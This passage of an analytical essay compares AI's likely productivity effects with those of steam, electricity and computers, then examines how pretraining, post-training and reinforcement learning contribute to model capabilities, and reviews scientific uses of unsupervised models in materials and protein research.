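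Crafts's 2001 paper estimates that electricity added 0.56 percentage points a year to American growth from 1899 to 1929, and 0.98 points a year in the 1920s. About 0.7 of the 0.98 points is a spillover, which he took from work by David and Gavin Wright. They found that industries that adopted unit drive faster also had a larger acceleration in total factor productivity. From this they attributed to unit drive 2.4 points, or about half, of the rise in manufacturing's yearly productivity growth from 0.5% before 1919 to 5.3% after it. Manufacturing was roughly 30% of the economy, so those 2.4 points added about 0.7 points to growth in the whole economy.

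Without the spillover, electricity would have added only about 0.3 points a year in its best decade, less than steam added at its peak. So the claim that electricity was much bigger than steam depends on a correlation across industries, and managers who installed motors early may also have made other improvements early. Records of individual factories would allow a better test, but the manuscript returns of the American manufacturing census no longer exist. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) fills part of this gap with state reports on North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926.

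Alexander Field's correction, that commercial power depended more on the steam turbine than on the dynamo, shortens the delay between invention and productivity gains. A dynamo turns motion into current, so cheap current also needs a cheap source of motion. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) dates the dynamo to 1871 and the steam-turbine generator to 1884. The productivity surge that began in 1919 therefore came 48 years after the dynamo but 35 years after the turbine generator.

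### Computers

Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989.

David thought the economy was in a long transition, in which firms needed new equipment, skills, rules and habits before they could benefit from computers. He warned that the transition was not guaranteed to end well, because firms might spend heavily on ideas that failed.

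Crafts disagreed that there was much of a paradox. His 2003 paper estimates that computers, software and communications equipment contributed 0.68 percentage points a year from 1974 to 1990, 0.87 from 1991 to 1995 and 1.79 from 1996 to 2001. By these estimates, computers were already adding nearly twice as much when Solow made his remark as steam had at its peak. Crafts thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much so soon. His argument answers Solow's remark about computers, but it doesn't explain why productivity growth from other sources had collapsed.

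By Crafts's 2001 figures, the computer's contribution in the late 1990s was 1.86 points, or 1.15 without software and communications equipment. The price data favour computers over steam, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done so for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adds a little under 0.2 points a year.

The boom didn't last. An industry-by-industry study by Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Jon Samuels, described in the Cato Institute's *Understanding Growth Slowdown*, found that growth picked up from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s and was slow afterwards. Output per hour rose by less than 1% a year in 2016 and 2017, according to the economist Peter Orszag. If growth of about 1.5% was normal before the boom, ten years at the 2.8% that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported left output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been,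 a large but one-time gain.

The computer raised growth for only about a decade, a pattern that Baily and colleagues associate with the light bulb rather than the dynamo. Yet most economists class the computer as a general-purpose technology, which suggests that such a technology can raise growth for only that long.

The computer's history also provides a test of David's method. *The Dynamo & the Computer* compares the timelines of the two technologies. In 1990, Intel's first memory chip (1969) was about as old as the light bulb (1879) had been in 1900. Electricity's surge began in 1919, so an exact parallel would have put the computer's surge at about 2009. It came in the mid-1990s and was over by 2009. David was right that a surge could follow a long disappointment, but electricity's timeline would have been a poor guide to its date.

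### The three compared

| | Steam (Britain) | Electricity (United States) | Computers (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First practical use | Watt's engine, 1769 | Motor in a factory, about 1883 | Mass-market personal computers, 1977 |
| Wide adoption | Steam matches water power, 1830 | Motors supply most factory power, about 1920 | Over half of employed adults use a computer at work, by 2003 |
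| Years to wide adoption | 61 | 37 | 26 at most |
| Peak yearly contribution to growth | 0.38 points, 1850–70 | 0.98 points, 1919–29 | 1.79 points, 1996–2001 |
| Years from first use to peak | 81–101 | 36–46 | 19–24 |

The peak figures are not strictly comparable, because electricity's includes a spillover and measures growth in total output, while those for steam and computers include no spillover and measure growth in output per worker. Still, the peaks differ by a factor of nearly five, so "as important as steam" and "as important as computers" are very different forecasts.

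Acemoglu's estimate for AI, 0.07 percentage points a year, lies between steam's annual contributions just before and just after 1830. Aghion's latest estimate, 1.08 points, slightly exceeds electricity's contribution in the 1920s, and the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, 2.1 points, exceeds the contribution of computers in their best years. These forecasts cover only total factor productivity, while the historical figures also count the growth of equipment. Amodei has suggested growth rates of 10% or more, which none of the three technologies produced.

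The delays get shorter from left to right, and some writers expect the trend to continue. Niall Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, concludes from the computer's record that AI will probably affect productivity sooner than earlier technologies did, though perhaps not spectacularly. The causes of delay partly support this. The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, which summarises a later paper by Crafts, attributes delay to the time it takes for the technology to improve, equipment prices to fall and firms to reorganise. AI has improved quickly and the price of computing has fallen fast, so the remaining uncertainty is mostly about how quickly firms will reorganise.

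But the trend toward shorter delays depends on the choice of starting dates. If we count from the completion of ENIAC in 1945, computers took 51 years to reach their best period, longer than electricity did. The trend also rests on just three cases, and three numbers in random order would be in descending order one time in six.

### Putting AI on the same clock

In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) compare generative AI with electricity, computers and the internet. They date up to three milestones for each technology: a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard.

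| | Electricity | Computers | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | Edison's lamp and first power station, 1879–82 | Microprocessor, 1971 | AlexNet, 2012 |
| First usable product | Niagara transmission line, 1896 | Mass-market personal computers, 1977 | GPT-2, 2019 |
| Mass standard | – | IBM PC, 1981 | ChatGPT, 2022 |

Esposito and Zhang measure adoption from the first usable product. In the second quarter of 2026, seven years after GPT-2, 45% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs. Seven years after the first mass-market personal computers, 25% used a computer at work, and it took sixteen years for the share to reach 46%. The internet, which they date from its commercial opening in 1995, had reached 42% by 2001. By this measure, AI has spread much faster than the computer and about as fast as the internet.

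GPT-2 is an odd choice for a first usable product, since its makers did not think it good enough for practical use. Niagara is also a late starting point for electricity, since 250 motors designed by Frank Sprague were already running in American cities by the end of 1886. Both choices make AI look slower relative to electricity.

Whether AI's spread looks ordinary or unprecedented depends on the start date chosen for AI. Counted from 2012, AI took about thirteen and a half years to reach 45% of employed adults. Computers had reached roughly 40% at the same point after 1977, so AI looks only slightly faster. Counted from 2022, AI took three and a half years, and no earlier technology in the comparison came close. The start date also affects which technology is measured. AlexNet learned from labelled photographs, so counting from 2012 measures the spread of deep learning as a whole. Only the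 later dates measure the spread of models pretrained on unlabelled text.

The comparison is much more consistent if the timing for AI and the earlier technology starts at the same stage. The table shows where AI stands in late 2026 and when its largest yearly contribution would come if it followed the path of the computer or electricity exactly.

| AI's clock starts | AI's age | Computers were that old in | Peak if AI follows computers | Peak if AI follows electricity |
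|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (breakthrough) | 14 | 1985 | 2037–42 | 2049–59 |
| 2019 (first usable product) | nearly 8 | about 1985 | 2038–43 | 2042–52 |
| 2022 (mass standard) | 4 | 1985 | 2037–42 | – |

With any of the three starting dates, AI is at the stage computers had reached in about 1985, two years before Solow's remark. A comparison with electricity gives later dates, and a delay as long as that of Watt's engine would put AI's peak no earlier than 2093. The forecast therefore depends more on which technology AI resembles than on when AI began. Computers and electricity fit the claim that large effects will come within decades, but steam does not.

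Adoption figures for different technologies also count different things. Esposito and Zhang compare the share of workers who use AI or a computer with the share of factory horsepower that came from motors. A worker who asks a chatbot one question a week may count as a user, but a factory that drew a tenth of its power from motors had replaced a tenth of its steam and water power. Using AI this way requires much less change than rebuilding a mill, so AI's lead in users may not mean a lead in productivity.

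The timing of effects on employment can also mislead. In the computer era, existing firms cut jobs early, while new firms added them slowly. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later had 42% of American payroll jobs. In the industries most exposed to automation, the early losses at older firms are well established, but estimates of the later gains at new firms are too imprecise to be sure of.

Esposito and Zhang then built a model in which AI makes existing work cheaper and new products easier to start. If the improvement arrives all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6% before recovering. If it spreads over seven years, hours dip by only about a quarter of a percent and recover after roughly seven years, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the statistics. Payroll data to early 2026 showed no effect of exposure to language models, which rules out the sudden scenario but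 fits both the slow one and the possibility that AI has had no effect on total employment.

### What three cases can tell us about a fourth

A technology can disappoint for twenty years and still have large effects, as electricity and computers did. The three cases also show that fast adoption does not always bring fast growth immediately, and that the gains from general-purpose technologies vary in size.

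The three cases are much less useful for prediction. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a run will continue when nothing else is known. After n cases in a row, that chance is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so three long delays out of three would make a fourth 80% likely. The rule assumes that the cases are independent and were not chosen for their outcome, but computers run on electricity, and historians picked all three because they succeeded. Bekar and colleagues' example of the laser, which spread without upheaval, would already break the run.

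Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, studied five general-purpose technologies and found that a suitable base case for comparison is often missing. They warn that the order of events does not show what caused what. For example, American factories became more productive after they installed motors, but no one can observe how productive they would have been in the 1920s without unit drive.

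AI may not belong with these three technologies. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Ben Garfinkel (2023) accepts that general-purpose technologies usually transform societies very gradually. But he argues that if AI eventually replaces human labour in most domains, its closest parallels would be the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Those changes were far larger, but not faster. By Crafts's figures, British total factor productivity grew by only 0.3% a year from 1780 to 1831. However, people did all the inventing and reorganising then, whereas machines would do much of it in Garfinkel's scenario.

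## Is learning without labels the part that makes these systems general?

Between AlexNet and ChatGPT, AI developers moved from labelled photographs to unlabelled text. The claim that *unsupervised* learning will be the next general-purpose technology depends on that change being what made the systems useful in so many areas. But developers now do a lot more to a model after pretraining, much of it with human examples, human preferences or rewards. Which stage makes the systems general matters for the first of the three claims, that the technology is general, but hardly at all for the size of its effects.

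### How developers build a large model

Post-training is further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Nathan Lambert (2026) describes three methods, which developers now apply over many rounds.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers. In preference tuning, people choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with a program. The model attempts a mathematics problem or coding task many times, the program checks each result, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. Developers then put the finished model in a harness, software that lets it open files, run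 code, see the results and try again.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it. Testing this division requires experiments that change one stage and hold the others fixed.

In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tuned versions of GPT-3 on human examples and preferences, with the help of about 40 contractors. People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For users, a modest amount of human guidance did more to improve the answers than a hundredfold increase in size. But both models had learned from the same kind of raw text, so the guidance built on what the tuned model had learned in pretraining.

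Labels also help with any single task. *Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2024), a critique of common claims about language models, compares two results on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests. GPT-3, which saw only a few examples in its instructions, averaged 71.8. RoBERTa, a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 84.6. Later models are far better than either, but the comparison shows that a general model at the time could attempt every task but did worse on each than a model fine-tuned for it.

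The evidence on harnesses is weaker. Eloundou and colleagues estimate that adding software would more than triple the share of tasks a model could speed up, but they relied on raters' guesses.

### Experiments that separate pretraining from reinforcement learning

Commercial models are hard to study for this question because their training text is so large and varied that no one can say what a model had already learned before reinforcement learning. Some researchers have therefore trained small models on data they control completely.

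Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used computer-generated arithmetic problems set in stories, for example about animals in a zoo. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of problems that took two to ten operations to solve. Then they applied reinforcement learning and scored the model on its first attempt and on whether any of 128 attempts was right.

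The first-attempt score measures how reliably a model solves a problem, while the 128-attempt score measures whether it can solve the problem at all. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts. Its first-attempt score is 5%, but the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or 99.9%. If reinforcement learning raises the 5% to 60%, the first-attempt score rises to 60% but the 128-attempt score hardly changes, because the model could already solve the problem and has only become more reliable. A rise in the 128-attempt score means that the model can now solve problems it almost never solved before.

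Reinforcement learning raised only the first score on problems like those in pretraining. On longer problems it also raised the second score, by up to 42%, when the researchers trained the model on problems slightly too hard for it, with 11 to 14 operations. Training on problems that were far too hard or already familiar helped much less.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues told some problems in a second kind of story and varied how much of it the model saw in pretraining, always in its simplest form. Half of the later reinforcement learning used the new stories. When they made up none or only 0.1% of pretraining, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skill over to them. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems of 20 operations. In this simplified setting, reinforcement learning could greatly deepen a skill but could not extend it to a kind of story that was missing or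 very rare in pretraining, so the breadth came from prediction.

Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, a stage in which the model still predicts the next word but on data chosen to resemble the later exercises. With the same amount of computing, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes a related gap before reinforcement learning, when its models had learned the patterns of reasoning in their examples but had trouble combining them in new ways.

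Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles with every move correct.

The loss at the end of pretraining predicted how well a model would play after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Longer pretraining also made a model improve faster once reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves the model already favoured on easy puzzles, and on hard ones it brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, although it also reinforced some wrong ones. Shen and colleagues repeated part of the work with a language model trained on mathematical text and found the same link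 between longer pretraining and better results from reinforcement learning.

The chess models also suggest how developers should divide their computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning, a split that the leading laboratories rarely disclose. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning was about 5% of a small budget and 32% of a large one. Once a model has had enough pretraining, more of it brings diminishing returns, and reinforcement learning is a better use of the remaining computing. This fits Lambert's account of the industry, which compares the cost of complete post-training at the frontier to that of pretraining in early 2023, when most researchers could no longer afford to pretrain models.

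In chess, a system can learn from rewards alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero became a superb player by playing against itself, without any human games. Shen and colleagues say this is not yet practical for language, because a model that starts from scratch almost never earns a reward. A model choosing at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 pieces would produce one particular ten-piece answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. Pretraining improves the model enough that some attempts succeed.

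### Why OpenAI's chief scientist still starts with prediction

Jakub Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly ways to harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. As evidence, he published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, a figure laboratories usually keep secret.

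Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The loss is an average of natural logarithms, so the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and has risen by about 17% a year since.

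Raschka thinks the chart confirms that pretraining never stopped improving. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out the small gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, and that pretraining began to matter again with GPT-5.3. His reading fits the earlier years better than Raschka's, but the 2026 figures show that pretraining is not exhausted.

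How far they rule it out depends on the measurement. The sample of code is small, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Putting more code into the training text also lowers the loss on code without making the model better at history. Still, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that falls in loss have come with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, which a change in the mix of text alone would not explain.

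### What reinforcement learning has added since 2024

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 study of scaling laws, answered Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He used a comparison of models to give reinforcement learning more of the credit. Pretraining loss, he explains, doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so two models can predict text equally well and differ greatly in what they can do. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale.

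| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5, a larger model, predicted text better than GPT-4o but scored only ten points higher. It typically gave the correct token a probability of about 41.6%, against 40.5% for GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also predicted text nearly equally well, and they scored 130, 133 and 140.

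The table has no model with both GPT-4.5's pretraining and o3's reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether the two gains add up. The chess results suggest that better pretraining makes reinforcement learning more effective. The index may also overstate the gains from reinforcement learning, because benchmark questions usually have checkable answers, which developers need in order to give rewards. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had improved much less on open-ended work.

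The timing of progress supports the same conclusion as Kaplan's comparison. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI, finds that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before. Reasoning models arrived at roughly the same time. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) later split the trend by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024 and still continues. OpenAI's progress sped up about twofold in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, as we would expect if that method caused both jumps. Others credit the later jump to coding agents that help develop their successors, and the timing alone can't rule that out.

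The forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) go further in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. Nobody has built such a system, but if they are right, unsupervised learning would already have made most of its contribution.

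### Kaplan's account of algorithmic progress

Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than greater computing power to the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had generally overestimated the number. That limit is about 320 times what GPT-3 needed, and on the 2020 scaling curve an increase of that size would lower the loss by only about a quarter. Kaplan still regards computing as perhaps the most important resource for research, because people find better algorithms by running experiments.

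Outside estimates all show training efficiency improving fast, but at different rates. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites gains of about threefold a year from pretraining alone between 2012 and 2023, and finds gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025 with post-training included. The higher range measures how much less computation a later model needs to match an earlier one, which is easier than reaching a new level of capability. The periods and methods also differ, so we can't attribute the whole difference to post-training.

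"Algorithmic progress" covers both better pretraining and better rewards. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the pretraining gains into those from better text and those from better model designs. They trained small models using combinations of the public model designs and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the computing needed for a given score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. The product is a 44-fold gain in six years, or slightly less than a doubling every year.

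Rogers and Luccioni complained that developers enlarged their models and their data at the same time, so nobody could tell which caused the improvement. Patel and Han addressed a related question by comparing designs and texts instead of sizes, and their results complicate the view that learning without labels is the whole explanation. In 2019 the text was a collection of about 9 billion tokens, similar to GPT-2's. By 2025 the best public collections drew on the whole web and used a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. The classifier was itself trained on labelled examples, so supervised learning was used to select the unlabelled text.

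Patel and Han doubt that the 12-fold figure holds for the largest models, which have room to learn from both good and poor text. They also think their test undervalues better designs, because a good design makes a huge training run possible.

### The supply of human text

If pretraining improves mainly through its data, the amount of data left matters. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, and that developers would use it up sometime between 2026 and 2032. Patel and Han write that today's largest training runs use hundreds of trillions of tokens. If that is literally right, the biggest developers have already reached Epoch AI's central estimate.

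Developers now train these systems on more text because small models are cheaper to run than large ones. They keep training a small model long after it would have been more efficient to enlarge it. According to Patel and Han, they use up to 100 times as much text per parameter as would make training most efficient.

Synthetic data, meaning text that models write, is the obvious way to get more training data. Patel and Han report that laboratories use it widely, but did not test whether it can extend a collection without making models worse. The chess study gives a partial answer. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned their models on lines of play sampled from the pretrained models, each followed by the puzzle's correct solution, which added new information. For the larger models, this worked better on hard puzzles than training on the solution alone, at least when a model had 16 attempts.

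Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works the same way, because the model writes the attempts and the checker adds the information. Developers can therefore make as much useful data as they like for code, mathematics and games. They have no such checker for a biography or a legal judgement, so a shortage of human text would slow improvement most on tasks like these, where models depend on it most. OpenAI's loss fell during 2026 with no sign of a shortage, but OpenAI measured that loss on code.

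### LeCun's objection to text

LeCun, a leading populariser of self-supervised learning, thinks the industry has applied it to the wrong data. In talks he has compared a language model with a small child. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and some two million optic nerve fibres have each carried roughly a byte a second. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as a large model gets from text that would take a person many lifetimes to read. From it the child has learned things that people mostly don't write down, such as that unsupported objects fall and that cups can tip over.

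He also argues that a system that writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending the answer irrecoverably off course, a 1,000-token answer stays on course 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never does.

LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, is still unsupervised but avoids the blur that came from predicting video frames directly. It turns the visible and hidden parts of a scene into short descriptions and predicts one description from the other, so it can ignore unpredictable detail such as the movement of leaves. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned this way from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms in 65% to 80% of attempts. LeCun left Meta at the end of that year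 to build such "world models" at his own company.

LeCun's argument about accumulating errors has become less convincing. It assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but models trained with reinforcement learning often check their work and start again, and the software around them shows them when their code fails. His comparison of bytes is also loose, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while text is already condensed. His point about the physical world is harder to dismiss. Someone who fits a boiler or cares for a patient uses knowledge that text covers poorly, and such work makes up much of the economy that Gordon described. If LeCun is right, today's language models will spread less widely than their admirers expect, but his remedy would make learning without labels more important.

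### One technology or several

The case so far depends on there being a single technology to call general-purpose. Rogers and Luccioni include the idea that language models are "general-purpose technologies" among five common claims that are not wholly false but need many caveats. Two of their objections to generality are that small changes in the wording of a request could change a model's answer, and that many models had seen the benchmarks in training, so a good score didn't show that they could handle something new. Their evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, and models are probably less sensitive to wording now.

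Their definition is a bigger problem for the label. They call a model a large language model if it models and can generate text, if it has learned from at least about a billion tokens, and if people reuse what it has learned for other tasks. A table of word-sequence counts from Google Books meets this definition. No one would call such a table a general-purpose technology, so "language models" can't be the right category to describe that way.

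David Karpf, a media scholar at George Washington University, sees language models as an incremental advance on older machine learning. Neural networks, next-word prediction and reinforcement learning all predate ChatGPT by decades, which supports his view. But incremental advances can still change who can use a technology, as GPT-3 did by letting people describe a new task instead of collecting labelled data for it. If Karpf is right that language models are incremental, the general-purpose technology is machine learning as a whole, and some of its gains are already in the productivity figures.

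In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (2021), the economists Ekaterina Prytkova and Simone Vannuccini propose calling AI a large technical system instead of a general-purpose technology. The historian Thomas Hughes used the term for networks of equipment, organisations and rules that grow together. In their view, the system includes the models as well as chips, data centres, collections of data and the few companies that run them. Hughes paid special attention to whichever part lagged behind and held up the others. For AI, that might be the supply of text now and electricity later.

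Hughes's idea is useful for thinking about timing because it directs attention to the current bottleneck. It is less convincing as an alternative to the label "general-purpose technology", because he developed it from the history of electric power, which nearly every economist also calls a general-purpose technology. The same network can be a large technical system to its builders and a general-purpose technology to the firms that connect to it.

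That leaves unsupervised learning, deep learning and AI as candidates for the general-purpose technology. Unsupervised learning is too narrow, and by Bekar and colleagues' rule it would be only a component, like the dynamo. It gives these systems their breadth, and nothing yet replaces it for language. But on its own it produces a model that only continues text, and for several retinal tasks labelled photographs served the same purpose. AI is too broad because it also covers the hand-written rules of the 1960s, which share almost no methods with today's models and were never widely used.

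Deep learning best fits the description of a general-purpose technology. It includes AlexNet, the retinal models, AlphaZero and the current language models, all of which adjust the parameters of many-layered networks to reduce an error or increase a reward. It has most of the six characteristics on Bekar and colleagues' list, and pretraining on unlabelled data is the component that extended it beyond tasks with prepared labels. Choosing deep learning also sets the start date at 2012, which makes AI's spread look least remarkable.

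## What learning from unlabelled data has done in science

Pretraining on unlabelled data gives today's general models their breadth, but we can't tell from breadth alone how large their effects will be. The effects could be largest in science, because a new method of invention can raise growth for longer than a tool that only makes existing work cheaper. The clearest evidence comes from research using models trained mostly on raw data, without the rewards and human examples that general models now depend on.

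### Predicting materials from abstracts

A thermoelectric material turns a temperature difference into electricity, so it could recover waste heat from an engine. Good ones are rare, because few compounds conduct electricity well without also conducting heat. *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for new ones using a small model trained on about 3.3 million research abstracts published between 1922 and 2018. The researchers did not label the abstracts or build any knowledge of chemistry into the model.

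The researchers used Word2vec, a method that trains a model to predict the words around a given word. Training gives each word a vector, here a list of 200 numbers, and words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors. The five materials with vectors closest to that of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery cathode, were also battery cathodes. Simple arithmetic on the vectors also solved about half of a set of scientific analogies, such as finding that iridium–manganese is to "antiferromagnetic" as nickel–iron is to "ferromagnetic".

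Such a model treats chemical formulas as words, so the researchers could measure how closely the vectors for a formula and for "thermoelectric" point in the same direction. They used this similarity to rank 7,663 compounds that no abstract had mentioned alongside thermoelectric terms. Other scientists had already calculated each compound's power factor, one component of thermoelectric performance. The ten highest-ranked compounds had an average power factor of 40.8, compared with 11.5 for all the candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. The links behind a prediction were easy to trace. One compound ranked highly because it often appears near terms such as "band gap" and "photovoltaic applications", which also appear near "thermoelectric".

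Tshitoyan and colleagues then tested the method on past literature. They trained separate models on the abstracts available before each year from 2001 to 2018 and checked each model's top 50 predictions against later papers. Within five years, scientists had studied the predicted materials as thermoelectrics at eight times the rate of randomly chosen unstudied materials, and at three times the rate of those with a band gap, an electronic property that most thermoelectrics need.

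The model's top five predictions from abstracts before 2009 included copper gallium telluride, which was first reported as a thermoelectric in 2012 and is now one of the best. Researchers proposed two others eight or nine years after the model would first have listed them. Nobody had studied the remaining two, which contain expensive or toxic elements.

This test shows what scientists went on to study, not what works, so a model of research abstracts could score well by predicting fashions in research. A comparison with laboratory measurements partly answers this worry. For 83 materials, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the measured power factor, compared with 0.31 for the physics calculations. But chemists had already measured these 83, so the model's training abstracts probably described them as thermoelectrics. Tshitoyan and colleagues did not make any new material themselves.

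The method proved useful for filtering candidate materials. *Unsupervised discovery of solid-state lithium ion conductors*, also from 2019, describes a similar approach to battery materials. Because reliable measurements were scarce, the researchers grouped materials by similarity instead of predicting how well each conducts. They then ran computationally demanding physics calculations only on materials that resembled the good conductors. Word2vec is now outdated. It gives each word one fixed vector, whereas a language model adjusts a word's vector to the sentence, as *14 examples of how LLMs can transform materials science and chemistry* points out. The vectors also depend on the text used to train them, a problem that Radaković, Batalović and Novaković (2026) were still investigating in *Word embeddings as autonomous predictors in materials design*.

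### Proteins and genomes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists know the sequences of billions of proteins but have determined the shapes of only a few hundred thousand by experiment. A protein language model learns from the sequences alone, by predicting amino acids that the training program has hidden.

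Predicting hidden amino acids teaches a model about shape because of how proteins evolve. Suppose two amino acids far apart on the chain touch in the folded protein, and one must be positively charged and the other negatively charged. If a mutation reverses the first charge, the protein works again only when a second mutation reverses the other. Across a family of related proteins, the hidden amino acid may be positive half the time and negative half the time, but its partner always has the opposite charge. A model that ignores the partner incurs a penalty of 1 bit at the hidden position, while one that uses it incurs almost none, so training favours models that have learned which positions touch.

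Rao, Meier and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *Transformer protein language models are unsupervised structure learners* that a model trained without any protein structures still learns which parts of a protein touch when it folds. They needed only 20 proteins of known structure to work out how to extract these contacts from the model. Lin, Akin and colleagues (2023) then trained models of up to 15 billion parameters and added a component that converts a model's internal representation into a full three-dimensional structure. They used it to predict the structures of more than 600 million proteins, mostly from microbes. The added component was trained on known structures, and its predictions were less accurate than those of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's slower system, which compares each protein with its relatives.

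The same models give a rough guide to how mutations affect a protein's function. If a model gives the normal amino acid at some position a probability of 40% and a mutant 0.1%, the mutant scores log₂(0.001/0.4), or −8.6 bits, and probably damages the protein. A mutant with a probability of 20% scores only −1 bit and is probably harmless. These scores agree moderately well with laboratory measurements of mutations, but larger models have not always given better scores. On ProteinGym, a collection of such measurements from 2023, the version of Lin's model with 650 million parameters did slightly better than the one with 15 billion, even though the larger version was better at predicting sequences.

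Laboratory tests have confirmed some designs by such models. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, used a model called ESM3 to design a fluorescent protein whose sequence matches the closest known fluorescent protein at only 58% of positions. The first design that worked was about fifty times dimmer than natural fluorescent proteins, but a second round starting from it produced one of normal brightness. The researchers guided the model by supplying the key amino acids around the part of the protein that emits light. They had trained it on structures and descriptions of function as well as sequences, so the result can't be attributed to unlabelled sequences alone.

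Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) trained a model, Evo 2, on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all branches of life. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) adapted Evo models to a family of small viruses that infect bacteria, then used the models to write complete genomes based on one well-known virus. The team built about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Few people would have expected random changes on this scale to leave any virus working.

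### Where simple methods did as well

The method has disappointed in the study of single cells. Instruments can measure how active each of about 20,000 genes is in one cell, and public databases hold tens of millions of these profiles. Several groups pretrained models to fill in values hidden from them, hoping to produce a general model of the cell that could predict the effect of a drug or a mutation.

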